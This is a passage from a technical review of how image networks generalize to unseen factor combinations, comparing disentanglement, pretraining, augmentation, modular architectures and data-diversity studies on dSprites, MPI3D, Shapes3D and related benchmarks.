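Träuble and colleagues prove that if the factors are correlated, a disentangled code cannot reach the best possible likelihood, so the training objective favours a code that mixes them. According to Schott and colleagues' summary of the experiments, the learned codes reproduced the correlations in the data.

The L-shaped training set on MPI3D shows how a code that mixes the factors could beat one that separates them. The L has 444 robot arm positions, which is 6 × 74, so one could straighten it into a strip 74 cells long and 6 cells wide. A code with one component for distance along the strip and one for distance across it would have independent components, apart from some distortion at the corner. The first component would mean vertical position in one leg of the L and horizontal position in the other. This code could describe every training image but none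 from the withheld block. There is no evidence that any of the models learned this code, but the objective would reward it.

The interpolation and extrapolation splits don't have this problem, because removing whole values leaves the remaining factors independent. If the correlation matters, the methods should therefore do worst on composition. They do on dSprites with unambiguous rotations, where β-VAE scores 0.95 on interpolation and 0.04 on composition, and Ada-GVAE scores 0.93 and 0.09. The plain CNN also does worse on composition, but its score falls only from 1.00 to 0.53. The evidence on MPI3D is less clear, because all the OOD scores are low.

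*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with labels for every factor, a model can't put correlated factors into independent parts of its code. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. Among images with the same horizontal position, for example, the part of the code for horizontal position should carry no information about the part for vertical position. Models trained this way performed better when the correlation changed between training and test. Leaving a whole block of combinations out of training is a harder case, because a penalty computed on training images does not directly constrain the codes of images in that block.

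### When the decoder gets the true factors

Decoders can also fail, even when given a perfect code. In their 2021 study, Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a lower reconstruction error than the complete models but still failed to draw the withheld combinations.

Schott and colleagues' readout succeeded with the same kind of input, but its output was different. Copying a position requires no information about the shape, whereas a network that draws a square on the right must combine shape and position in every pixel.

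Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, looked inside such decoders. They reduced the task to drawing one blurred dot at a position (x, y), with x and y supplied separately, and withheld the dots in a central square region. Every x and every y still appeared in training. The networks mostly failed in the withheld region, whichever way the researchers encoded the coordinates, and drew several dots instead of one. The output for an unseen position was roughly the sum of two familiar responses:

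output(x, y) ≈ output(x, average of training y) + output(average of training x, y)

The network had in effect combined memorized pictures with the same x-coordinate and memorized pictures with the same y-coordinate. Liang and colleagues also found that each successive layer separated the two coordinates less. So a network can mix factors again before the output, even if its input separates them.

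Two changes fixed the problem. The first gave each coordinate value its own picture-sized grid of weights, with penalties that kept the grids simple. The network then drew dots correctly even when the withheld region was a corner. For the second, Liang and colleagues added training pictures of vertical and horizontal stripes, each of which shows one coordinate alone. From stripes alone, the network learned to draw crossing stripes at unseen positions, and from a small number of dots it learned to keep only the intersection. The number of training images needed for 90% accuracy on an image N pixels wide grew roughly as N³ with dots alone but only in proportion to N with stripes.

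The stripes show the network each factor in isolation. This is easy to do with a blurred dot but much harder with a robotic arm, because any photograph that shows the arm's horizontal position also shows its vertical position. Liang and colleagues call their task a toy and leave standard image sets to future work.

Researchers continue to propose designs that build separation into the network. Object-centric models, which give each object in a scene its own code, have had mixed results. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, instead represent an object as a sum of pairs, each binding a role to its value:

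object = (shape ⊗ square) + (colour ⊗ red) + …

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. An attention layer can then look up or replace the value in one role and leave the rest alone. The researchers tested a single layer on a version of Montero and colleagues' task that withheld combinations such as red squares. This layer had a lower error than one layer of ordinary attention or a small ResNet, even when they added a component that mixed two factors.

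The network was given factor values by hand instead of images. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz list this as a limitation and suggest that a learned encoder could supply the factors, since earlier work has recovered disentangled factors from images. The 2022 results of Montero and colleagues give reason to doubt this would work. Their encoders recovered the factors well for combinations seen in training, but this method would also need the factors for the withheld combinations.

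### Unhelpful, insufficient or missing where it counts?

In a control experiment by Schott and colleagues, a correct code raised the score for predicting factor values to nearly 1, so disentanglement can help with that task. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel's results show only that a stronger β penalty is a poor way to get useful codes.

Disentanglement is not enough for generating images. Decoders failed on dSprites and on the blurred dot even when given the true factors as input. This matters less for the benchmark, because its models output factor values rather than images.

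The most likely explanation for the benchmark results is that the codes are not disentangled outside the training data. Montero and colleagues observed this directly on all three image sets, though they used different splits from Schott and colleagues and the effect was weakest on MPI3D. Computing the four methods' disentanglement scores only on images from the withheld 34 × 34 block would test this directly on the benchmark. If a code scored well there and the readout still failed, the explanation would be wrong.

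The benchmark also doesn't test whether disentangled codes let a model learn a new task from few labels, which is one of their claimed advantages. Montero and colleagues accept that there is evidence for this on some tasks. Schott and colleagues trained the readout on every label in the training set, so a method that needed only a hundred would have gained no advantage from that.

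## Did ImageNet pretraining or methods built for robustness help?

Pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on the photographs in MPI3D from 0.22 to 0.54, but did not improve its composition score, which went from 0.26 to 0.24. Schott and colleagues trained ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and DenseNet both from random weights and from ImageNet-pretrained weights.

### The same networks with and without pretraining

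For the pretrained versions, Schott and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that has an output for each factor, then continued training all the weights on the benchmark images. The two ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and DenseNet on the smaller ImageNet-1k. The table shows R² on the extrapolation split, without pretraining and then with it.

| Image set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet |
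|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, photographs | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.07 → 0.39 |
| MPI3D, rendered | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.04 → 0.34 |
| Shapes3D | 0.63 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 0.35 | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| CelebGlow | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| dSprites | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.64 → 0.38 |

Pretraining improved all three networks' scores on the MPI3D photographs by 0.21 to 0.32. On the rendered version of the same scene, only DenseNet kept the gain. ResNet-50's score there dropped slightly, but the standard deviation was 0.10 without pretraining and 0.16 with it, so the drop is weak evidence that pretraining hurt. On Shapes3D, both ResNets extrapolated worse after pretraining. Pretraining hardly changed the ResNets' scores on CelebGlow, even though its faces look more like ImageNet's photographs than white hearts do.

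The pretrained networks could have made their gain on the photographs without learning to extrapolate. A network that predicts every familiar value exactly, and the nearest familiar value for each unfamiliar one, would score 0.78, well above the best pretrained network. Part of the gain could also come from the arbitrary numbering of the colours, because which wrong answers a network gives on the two colour factors can change the average by up to 0.59.

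Colour may also explain the losses on Shapes3D, where a network scores badly if it labels pink as red, its neighbour on the colour wheel. Pretraining could therefore lower the score if it makes a network better at recognising which colours look alike. Separate scores for each factor would answer both questions.

The composition results are easier to interpret because every colour number appears in training. On the photographs, ResNet-101 rose from 0.26 to 0.37 and DenseNet from 0.44 to 0.49, while ResNet-50 fell slightly. All three still scored below the 0.54 that a model would get by predicting the other five factors exactly and always using the training mean for the arm.

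Camposampiero and colleagues also found no benefit from pretraining in their composition tests on six image sets. Their fine-tuned ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and DenseNet, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, generally did worse than networks trained from scratch.

The pretrained and unpretrained networks in the 2021 benchmark were also trained differently. Schott and colleagues trained the networks without pretraining for 500,000 steps and the pretrained ones for 50,000, and they used a learning rate five times lower for the pretrained ResNets. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the shorter training and lower learning rate. They also tried training only the new last layer and keeping the pretrained weights fixed, which gave consistently worse results, so the networks had to adapt their ImageNet features to predict the factors well.

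The models failed "regardless of pretraining" in the sense that none of the three pretrained networks passed every test. It would be wrong to conclude that pretraining made no difference, and Schott and colleagues observe that scores on MPI3D seem to rise when networks learn from additional data. The result also covers only ImageNet pretraining, and Uselis and colleagues have since tested newer pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO.

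### A study of 85,000 models

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reported more positive results in a much larger study from the same year, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models at DeepMind and found that pretraining and data augmentation brought large gains in many cases.

Like Schott and colleagues, they assume that the way factors produce an image stays the same between training and test. They write the distribution of images and factors as a product:

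p(y, x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here y is the list of factor values and x is the image. Only p(y), the frequency of each combination, changes. The renderer corresponds to p(x | y).

They then choose two factors from each image set. The model must predict one of them, the label. The other, which they call the nuisance attribute, changes between training and test.

| Image set | Label | Nuisance attribute | Nuisance values seen in training when others are withheld |
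|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, with added colours | Shape | Colour | 2 of 3 |
| MPI3D, photographs | Object shape | Object colour | 2 of 6 |
| Shapes3D | Object shape | Object colour | 2 of 10 |
| SmallNORB (pictures of toys) | Type of toy | Viewing angle | 4 of 18 |
| Camelyon17 (microscope images of cells) | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | 3 of 5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | Animal | Camera location | About three quarters of 324 |

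The test images cover all values of the two factors evenly in the controlled sets, and the training images depart from this in three ways:

- **Spurious correlation:** the label and the nuisance attribute go together in training. On dSprites, for example, each shape might almost always have its own colour. Wiles and colleagues add a small number N of images in which the two are independent. N must be at least 1, because otherwise nothing in the training set shows whether the label refers to the shape or to the colour.
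- **Low-data drift:** some values of the nuisance attribute are rare in training. There might be plenty of red and green shapes but only N blue ones.
- **Unseen data shift:** N is 0 for those values, so there are no blue shapes in training at all. The training set must still contain at least two colours, so that the model can learn that colour doesn't matter.

Only the unseen data shift puts test images outside the training support. Under the other two shifts, every combination can occur in training, though some are very rare, so these tests are easier than the OOD splits of Schott and colleagues.

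The 19 methods fall into five groups:

| Group | Methods | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, a vision transformer, an MLP | Change the network |
| Data augmentation | ImageNet augmentation, AugMix, RandAugment, AutoAugment, CycleGAN | Add altered copies of the training images |
| Domain generalization | IRM, DeepCORAL, domain MixUp, DANN, SagNet | Train the network towards features or predictions that do not depend on the nuisance attribute |
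| Adaptive methods | JTT, BN-Adapt | Give difficult images more weight, or adjust the network separately for each nuisance value |
| Representation learning | β-VAE, ImageNet pretraining | Learn an internal code before learning the task |

Unlike the other augmentation methods, CycleGAN learns how to alter images. Wiles and colleagues trained this generative network to change the nuisance attribute in an image while leaving everything else the same, for example turning a red heart green. They then trained the classifier on the altered images.

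DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, adds a second network that tries to predict the nuisance attribute from the classifier's internal features. The classifier minimises

(error on the label) − λ · (second network's error on the nuisance attribute)

so it does well when its features reveal the label but not, say, the colour. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Wiles and colleagues tried a range of settings for almost every method and repeated each with five random seeds. They usually chose the best settings on held-back images that resembled the training set. Schott and colleagues tuned a smaller share of their methods. They searched over training settings only for the plain CNN, and varied at most one parameter of the training objective for the unsupervised and weakly supervised methods.

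### What the 19 methods achieved

Wiles and colleagues draw seven conclusions from their results:

1. Several methods beat an ordinary ResNet, but none is always best. CycleGAN did best under spurious correlation, and pretraining did best under low-data drift. For unseen values, pretraining and ImageNet augmentation had the most consistently high ranks.
2. Pretraining is useful across many sets and shifts. It gave large improvements on dSprites, MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, but it did not reliably help on the cell images or the wildlife photographs.
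3. Hand-designed augmentation helps if the alteration resembles a factor that really varies. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but did harm on the cell images. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D and hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam.
4. Learned augmentation works under all three shifts, with the largest gains under spurious correlation.
5. Domain generalization algorithms bring limited improvement. DANN was the best of them, but it was rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation.
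6. The best method can change with the conditions. Hand-designed augmentation did poorly when the training set was small, while pretraining and CycleGAN held up. Adding wrong labels had little effect on the order of the methods.
7. The choice of label matters. When Wiles and colleagues asked for the colour of dSprites images and withheld some shapes, all the methods were almost perfectly accurate.

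The gains in the first few items are measured against a baseline. For spurious correlation and low-data drift, the charts in the main text show the percentage change compared with a ResNet, and for unseen values they show each method's rank. A method can rank first and still make many mistakes, so "large gains" in this study and "no model succeeds" in the other can both be true, even where the tests are similar.

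Results on the two practical sets are less encouraging than the summary suggests. Augmentation or DANN did best on unseen hospitals in Camelyon17. On unseen camera locations in iWildCam, a vision transformer and an MLP, the simplest network in the study, did best. The vision transformer had about 86 million weights, compared with 11 million for ResNet-18, but it did best only on iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues describe it as the most brittle network to train.

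Part of the pretrained network's lead may come from enlarging its input images, if the ordinary ResNet received them at their original size. Wiles and colleagues enlarged the pretrained network's images to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the three datasets that this study shares with the 2021 benchmark have images of 64 by 64.

### Predicting a factor or ignoring it

The main reason why the two studies seem to disagree is that they ask the models to do different things with the factor that changes. In the benchmark of Schott and colleagues, a model f must recover every factor from the image that the renderer g produces:

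f(g(y₁, …, yₙ)) = (y₁, …, yₙ)

In the study of Wiles and colleagues, it must recover only the label, whatever the nuisance attribute is:

f(g(y_label, y_nuisance)) = y_label

In the extrapolation test of Schott and colleagues, a network trained without olive objects must output 5, the number for olive, when shown one, and it has no way to learn that number. In the test of Wiles and colleagues, it only has to classify the object's shape, for example as a cube. It can do that by ignoring colour and using the outline, because all six shapes appear in training. This is how a network can cope with training on only two of MPI3D's six colours.

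Wiles and colleagues suggest that ImageNet pretraining helps because it makes a network insensitive to changes in scale, position and colour, but networks in the other study have to measure these quantities.

The difference also affects which methods one can use. Random colour changes help a classifier that should ignore colour, but Schott and colleagues could not use them and limited their augmentation to random erasing, noise, small shears and blur. CycleGAN would raise a similar difficulty, because it can only produce factor values for which it has examples.

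Ignoring a factor is not always easy, as dSprites shows. All the methods could name a colour when the shape was unfamiliar, but they were much less uniform at naming a shape when the colour was unfamiliar. A network can read the colour from any lit pixel, so it can pass without ever examining the shape. To name a blue heart after training on red and green ones, it has to use a part of the input that was empty in training. If the colours are pure, the blue channel is always zero, and the weights attached to it get no training signal:

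change in weight ∝ error × input = error × 0

The weights for the blue channel keep their random starting values, and at test time the network receives the whole outline of the heart through them. This would explain why pretraining and ImageNet augmentation were the two most consistent methods for unseen values. A pretrained network has already learned useful weights for the blue channel. The random colour changes in augmentation can reduce the saturation of a red heart, which puts part of its outline into that channel. Wiles and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it applies less well to MPI3D, where most colours are mixtures.

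The studies agree where they overlap. Schott and colleagues found that when a single factor is unfamiliar, their networks usually still predict the others well, such as the shape of an olive object when the color is unfamiliar. They count this as modularity in a network that otherwise fails, but it is close to what Wiles and colleagues count as success.

Composition tests fall between the two tasks. On MPI3D, a network only has to produce familiar outputs, but its estimate of the horizontal position must not depend on the vertical one, even though the two are correlated in training. This resembles spurious correlation with N = 0, because no training images show the missing combinations. The task is solvable in principle because the network gets separate labels for the horizontal and vertical positions. Methods that teach a network to ignore a factor could help if they applied to one output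 at a time, but DANN and random colour changes act on the features that all outputs share, so they would also remove information that another output needs.

### Learning from a previous generation

*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* proposes improving composition by changing how a network learns its internal representations. The method draws on a theory of how languages evolve, in which each generation learns the language from the one before, and regular rules survive because they are easier to pass on than a list of exceptions.

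The researchers split a network into a backbone, which turns an image into a code, and a task head, which turns the code into an answer. They divide the code into m groups of v numbers and apply a softmax function to each group:

z̄ᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ / τ)

The numbers in each group are then positive and add up to 1. When the temperature τ is low, one number is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the group works roughly like a word chosen from a vocabulary of v words. The researchers call this a simplicial embedding. Training then proceeds in generations:

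1. A new backbone, the student, learns to reproduce the words that the old backbone, the teacher, assigns to each image. The researchers draw these words at random according to the teacher's probabilities.
2. The student and a new task head train together on the actual task.
3. The student becomes the teacher of the next generation.

Performance was substantially worse when the researchers always passed on the teacher's most likely word instead of drawing words at random. With random draws, if the teacher gives 99% probability to one word for an image, the student gets almost the same word each time and learns it quickly. If the teacher is undecided, the word keeps changing and is hard to learn. The researchers argue that a teacher tends to be confident about rules that hold for many images, such as one word for all blue objects, so these rules get passed on.

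They also explain why a network is unlikely to find such a code by chance. Three factors with three values each give 27 combinations, which can be matched to 27 codes in 27! ways, or about 10²⁸. Each part of the code stands for one factor in only 3! × (3!)³ = 1,296 of these. These orderly codes have much shorter descriptions because they need one rule per value instead of one entry per combination, and the researchers expect repeated relearning to favour them.

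On Shapes3D, a ResNet-18 had to predict a weighted sum of the three colours and the object's size. Neither softmax groups nor repeated generations alone improved its results on new combinations compared with ordinary training, but using both improved them significantly. A network that first learned the true factor values did better still.

The researchers checked whether the codes had become more orderly by measuring the correlation between distances in the code and distances in the true factors. With softmax groups alone, the correlation levelled off after about 200 passes through the training set and then slowly declined. With generations added, it kept rising and reached a clearly higher level.

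It is unclear how iterated learning would do on the 2021 benchmark. Nearly all the models there passed the composition split on Shapes3D, but they had about 153,000 training images. The iterated-learning experiment used 8,000 images for training and testing together, so the improvement may mostly reflect better learning from little data. The researchers also report better generalization on other controlled image sets, including dSprites and MPI3D, but their version of MPI3D had only 10 of the 40 positions on each arm axis. A network would have to pass the full MPI3D split to count against the benchmark's negative result. The researchers say the main drawback is slow training, because each generation relearns many of the same features.

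*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) is a closer test of the 2021 result because it uses the original composition splits of Shapes3D and MPI3D. The Shapes3D split is so easy that only the MPI3D result could change the conclusion.

### Separate parts for separate factors

Another option is to give each factor its own part of the network. Camposampiero and colleagues tested this alongside newer general-purpose designs, including two kinds of vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. On composition tests, networks with a complete sub-network for each factor scored an average of 21 percentage points higher than ConvNeXt, the best of the general-purpose networks.

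Complete sub-networks are expensive, since a model that predicts six factors needs several times as many weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs), which separate only the beginning and the end. The prediction for factor i is

fᵢ = gᵢ ∘ m ∘ hᵢ

Here hᵢ is a first layer used only for factor i, m is a large middle part that all the factors share, and gᵢ is a small output layer for factor i. During training, an error in predicting colour updates the colour layers and the shared middle part but not the first layer for shape. The table shows the percentage of images on which each design got every label right, with ResNet-18 as the common starting point.

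| Image set | Ordinary ResNet-18 | AIN | Complete sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle images) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Additional weights | none | 6.4 to 16% | 300 to 600% |

AINs beat the ordinary network by about 23 points on average over the six sets, a large gain for so few extra weights. However, their design does not guarantee the invariance their name implies. The shared middle part still learns from mistakes about every factor, and nothing forces the shape output to stay the same when the colour changes. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither AINs nor complete sub-networks ensure that the factors are fully separate.

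When each factor has its own complete sub-network, the one that predicts horizontal position shares no weights with the one that predicts vertical position, so interference between outputs can't cause its errors. Each sub-network must still learn to ignore the other factors from images in which some combinations are missing, and on MPI3D at least one sub-network got its label wrong in 29% of the test images. Camposampiero and colleagues also trained the networks for up to 240 times as long, in case they would start to generalize late, and saw similar results.

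On MPI3D, their networks did significantly better overall than those of Schott and colleagues. They can't easily say why, because they also prepared the images differently, tested other models and had the networks choose from a list of labels instead of predicting numbers. Choosing from a list removes the extra penalty for numerically distant answers, so part of the improvement may come from the scoring. Running an AIN on the original MPI3D split, scored with R², would show how much of the improvement comes from the design.

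## Does more data help, or only more varied data?

Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in ten colours, so it has 100 combinations of digit and colour. Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on 40 of them. Its accuracy on the other 60, averaged over digit and colour, was 66%. When trained on 80 combinations, it reached 95% on the remaining 20. Both training sets had 60,000 images, so each combination had half as many images in the second set.

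Uselis and colleagues vary the numbers of images, factor values and combinations separately, which lets them compare the effect of more data with that of more varied data. The composition split of the 2021 benchmark doesn't allow this comparison, because Schott and colleagues withheld one fixed block of combinations from each image set.

### The grid

They choose two factors, take n values of each, and arrange the n² combinations in a square grid. The network trains on k combinations for each value, which makes n × k in total, and the test uses the other n × (n − k). The first value of one factor goes with the first k values of the other, the second value with the next k starting one place later, and so on, wrapping around at the end. For four colours and four shapes with k = 2, the grid looks like this:

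| | Square | Ellipse | Heart | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test | test |
| Green | test | training | training | test |
| Blue | test | test | training | training |
| White | training | test | test | training |

The training set has 8 combinations of colour and shape, and the test set has the other 8. Each colour and each shape occurs in two training combinations, so this is a composition split. Other properties, such as position and rotation, vary freely and have no labels. With 8 positions and 12 rotations, the training set would contain 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 images.

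The coverage k/n is the share of the grid used in training. It also determines how strongly the two factors are linked in the training data. Knowing the colour narrows the shape from n options to k, which gives log₂(n/k) bits of information, or one bit in the example above. The colour fully determines the shape at k = 1 and gives no information about it at k = n.

### A set-up that favours the network

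The network is a ResNet-50 with two output layers, one per factor, each of which picks a value from a fixed list. Uselis and colleagues trained it on five image sets:

- **dSprites:** size and rotation, using only hearts, which avoids the squares that look the same after a quarter turn.
- **Shapes3D:** object size and object colour.
- **Coloured MNIST:** digit and colour.
- **PUG:** rendered animals against various backgrounds, with up to 60 values of each.
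- **FSprites:** irregular outlines without symmetries, which the researchers drew for this study.

The researchers trained the network for 100 passes through the training images and kept the version that scored best on the test set. Researchers normally avoid this, but here they did it deliberately to find out what the network could do under the best conditions. A network selected without access to the test set would probably do worse, so this choice makes the failures more convincing and the successes less convincing.

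### Three values, two combinations each

In the basic setting, n = 3 and k = 2, so the network sees six combinations in training and is tested on three new ones. Accuracy on the six seen combinations was near 100% on every image set. On the new combinations, accuracy at naming the MNIST digit fell by about 78%.

That leaves roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing at random among three digits. A likely reason is that each colour occurs with only two of the three digits in training, so a network can use colour to rule out the third without error. Every test image shows a colour with the digit it was never paired with in training, so this shortcut is wrong on all of them.

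Performance on at least one factor in each image set dropped much less than on others in the same set, by 3% for orientation on FSprites and 17% for object colour on Shapes3D. An average over the two factors can therefore hide that a network predicts one almost perfectly and the other badly. The colour result is expected for a factor that can be identified from a few pixels.

### Four times as many images

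Uselis and colleagues tested whether more images would help by training the network on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images of the same combinations, and on up to 120,000 for dSprites and FSprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it used n = 3 and k = 1. With one combination per value, the training images might show only a red 0, a green 1 and a blue 2. The digit and colour labels then match on every training image, so the network can't learn from them which output should follow the shape and which the colour. If the two outputs learn the same function, at most one of them can be right on an unseen combination, so their average accuracy on unseen combinations can't exceed 50%, however many training images there are.

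The larger training sets may also contain fewer distinct images than their size suggests. In the original dSprites, three combinations of size and rotation, each at 32 × 32 positions, give only 3,072 different hearts. Unless the researchers rendered new ones, a set of 120,000 consists mostly of repeats.

A repeat of the experiment on MPI3D photographs is a fairer test. It used object shape and object colour with n = 3 and k = 2, so the training images contain enough information to tell the two factors apart. Adding more images of the same six combinations again did not improve performance on the unseen ones, but adding more values and more combinations did. The main conclusion therefore holds without the original experiment's flaw, though the evidence comes from one image set instead of four.

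In a comparison of network designs, a vision transformer trained on 182 of the 196 combinations in FSprites was 66% accurate on the other 14 with 60,000 training images and 57% accurate with 120,000. One comparison can't show that extra images do harm, but this one gives no sign that they help.

### More values and more combinations

Uselis and colleagues increased variety in two ways while keeping the number of images fixed. They raised n while withholding one combination per value (k = n − 1), and raised k while keeping n at its maximum. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved both times.

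The first of these changes two things together. At k = n − 1, coverage rises from 67% with three values to 90% with ten, so the link between the factors weakens as n grows. But the researchers also tested a full range of pairs of n and k, and the networks did better with more values even when k stayed the same, although coverage fell and the link got stronger. So a weaker shortcut can't be the whole explanation, and a larger set of values seems to help in its own right.

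One reason may be that training values lie closer together when there are more of them. For a factor with ten values, the researchers' rule picks numbers 0, 3 and 6 when n = 3, but all ten when n = 10. With all ten, an unseen combination of size and colour has nearer neighbours in the training data. The grid experiments don't separate this effect from that of variety itself.

The appendix gives exact figures for some settings, all with 60,000 training images:

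| Image set | Combinations seen | ResNet-50, accuracy on unseen combinations | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 40 of 100 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | 80 of 100 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| FSprites | 182 of 196 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

The transformer column adds a type of network that the 2021 benchmark lacked. The researchers tried a range of patch sizes, depths, widths and learning rates and concluded that the transformer did not beat the ResNet-50 on unseen combinations. Their table has one exception, coloured MNIST at 40% coverage, but the difference is small and both designs depend heavily on coverage.

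High coverage does not guarantee accuracy. On FSprites, the ResNet-50 still got one answer in five wrong when 13 of 14 combinations were present, even though colour or orientation then gives almost no information about shape.

### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues also took three measurements of the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that the two output layers take as input. They used images that cover the whole grid.

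Decodability is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen code. The probe trains on all combinations, including those the network never saw, so its accuracy measures whether the code contains the information at all.

Linearity measures how close the code is to a sum of one vector per factor value:

linearity = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − (u₁ + u₂)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f(x) is the code for image x, u₁ and u₂ are the vectors for its two factor values (say, "red" and "seven"), and f̄ is the average code. The formula has the same form as the benchmark's R² score, but is computed on the codes instead of the predictions. A value of 1 means that the code for every red seven is exactly the vector for "red" plus the vector for "seven".

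Orthogonality is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the two factors. It is near 0 if changing the colour moves the code in a direction unrelated to the digit.

As coverage increased, the networks went through three phases:

| Coverage | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Factors mixed |
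| 25 to 75% | 100% | 60 to 80% | Sum structure starts to appear |
| 75 to 100% | Stays at its plateau | Above 90% on most image sets | Linearity above 0.8, cosine similarity below 0.1 |

In the middle phase, the code already holds the information needed to name both factors, because a probe trained on all combinations makes no mistakes. But the network's own output layers, which learned from only some of the combinations, get 20 to 40% of the answers wrong for the rest. The codes for new combinations apparently fall in places that those layers did not learn to handle. This agrees with Montero and colleagues' finding that their encoders put withheld shapes in the wrong part of the code space.

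The boundaries between the phases are approximate, and the paper gives two versions of them. The table uses the figures from the main discussion, which omits coverage between 10 and 25%. The summary after that discussion starts the second phase at 10% and puts the limit for cosine similarity at 0.2 instead of 0.1. It also describes the second phase as lacking linear structure, while the discussion describes that structure as beginning to emerge.

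The first phase may also be partly an effect of the grid. With ten digits and ten colours, 10% coverage means k = 1, where the two labels are identical. FSprites has 14 values, so k = 2 already gives 14% coverage and only k = 1 falls below 10%. Only PUG, with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, has settings below 10% that a network could in principle solve. In the other sets, the "spurious features at low diversity" come from a task with no determinate answer.

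Linearity and accuracy rise together as coverage rises, but the researchers did not change one while holding the other fixed, so the phases do not show that the sum structure causes the good results. It is a plausible cause, since a network with a perfect sum code would need only two combinations per value. The experiments suggest that ordinary training produces such a code only after it covers about three quarters of the grid, when few unseen combinations remain.

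### Car models and viewing angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion five years earlier with convolutional networks, in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. Their grid has object categories along one side and viewpoints along the other, and the network must name both. They test, for example, whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

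The experiments used a new set of 15,000 realistic renderings of five car models in city streets, with varying light, clutter and partly hidden cars. The viewing angle was divided into five bins of 18 degrees. The experiments also used iLab-2M, which contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and MNIST digits at nine positions or nine sizes.

The design of Madan and colleagues has two advantages over the grid of Uselis and colleagues. First, the test combinations are the same for every training set. Madan and colleagues set aside a different viewpoint for each category and chose training combinations from the rest. In the study by Uselis and colleagues, the test set shrinks as k grows, so scores at different levels of coverage come from different tests. Second, Madan and colleagues chose the number of training images by adding more until accuracy on unseen combinations stopped improving,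 which took 3,400 images for the cars and 70,000 for the toys. Any later gain from variety therefore came after more images of the same kind had stopped helping.

With the number of images fixed, training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on unseen combinations and somewhat lowered it on familiar ones. The network has more kinds of picture to learn and fewer examples of each, which explains the drop. A developer who judges training sets by accuracy on familiar combinations will therefore tend to prefer the less varied set.

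Madan and colleagues checked whether variety helped only by adding viewpoints close to those in the test. They started with the nearest viewpoints and then added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose. This makes it less likely that networks trained on more combinations benefit only because some of those combinations are closer to the test ones, although the check covered viewing angles and not sizes or colours.

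Their other main result is that two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than one network with shared layers, while the shared network was equal or slightly better on familiar ones. Size did not explain the advantage, since a pair of separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat a widened shared one.

This casts doubt on one choice that Uselis and colleagues made to help the network. They trained both output layers on a shared body because they expected this to encourage feature reuse, but judging by the evidence of Madan and colleagues, it probably made unseen combinations harder. The drops at low coverage might be smaller with separate networks, which would fit the finding of Camposampiero and colleagues that a complete sub-network per factor improves composition. At k = 1, separate networks would not help, because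 the two labels would still be identical.

To explain the advantage, Madan and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the last convolutional layer. They gave each neuron that mainly distinguishes categories two scores between 0 and 1:

selectivity = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the preferred category across viewpoints)

Here â is the neuron's average response to the category that excites it most, and ā is its average response to the others. Suppose a neuron's response to the Thunderbird averages 0.9 and ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 depending on the angle, while its response to other cars averages 0.1. Both scores are then 0.8, and so is the specialization score, which is the square root of their product. For neurons that mainly distinguish viewpoints, the roles of category and viewpoint are reversed.

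Specialization rose as the training set gained combinations. Shared networks developed about half of each kind of neuron, but these neurons were less specialized than those in separate networks. Like the linearity results, this is a correlation between internal structure and accuracy. Linearity and specialization are related, because neurons that respond to one factor and ignore the other would give a code in which each factor contributes separately.

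The design of the network still matters when the data are varied. When Madan and colleagues removed the final pooling step of ResNet-18, which averages the features over the picture, accuracy on the digits at different positions fell to the baseline for naming the digit in unseen combinations.

### Later studies

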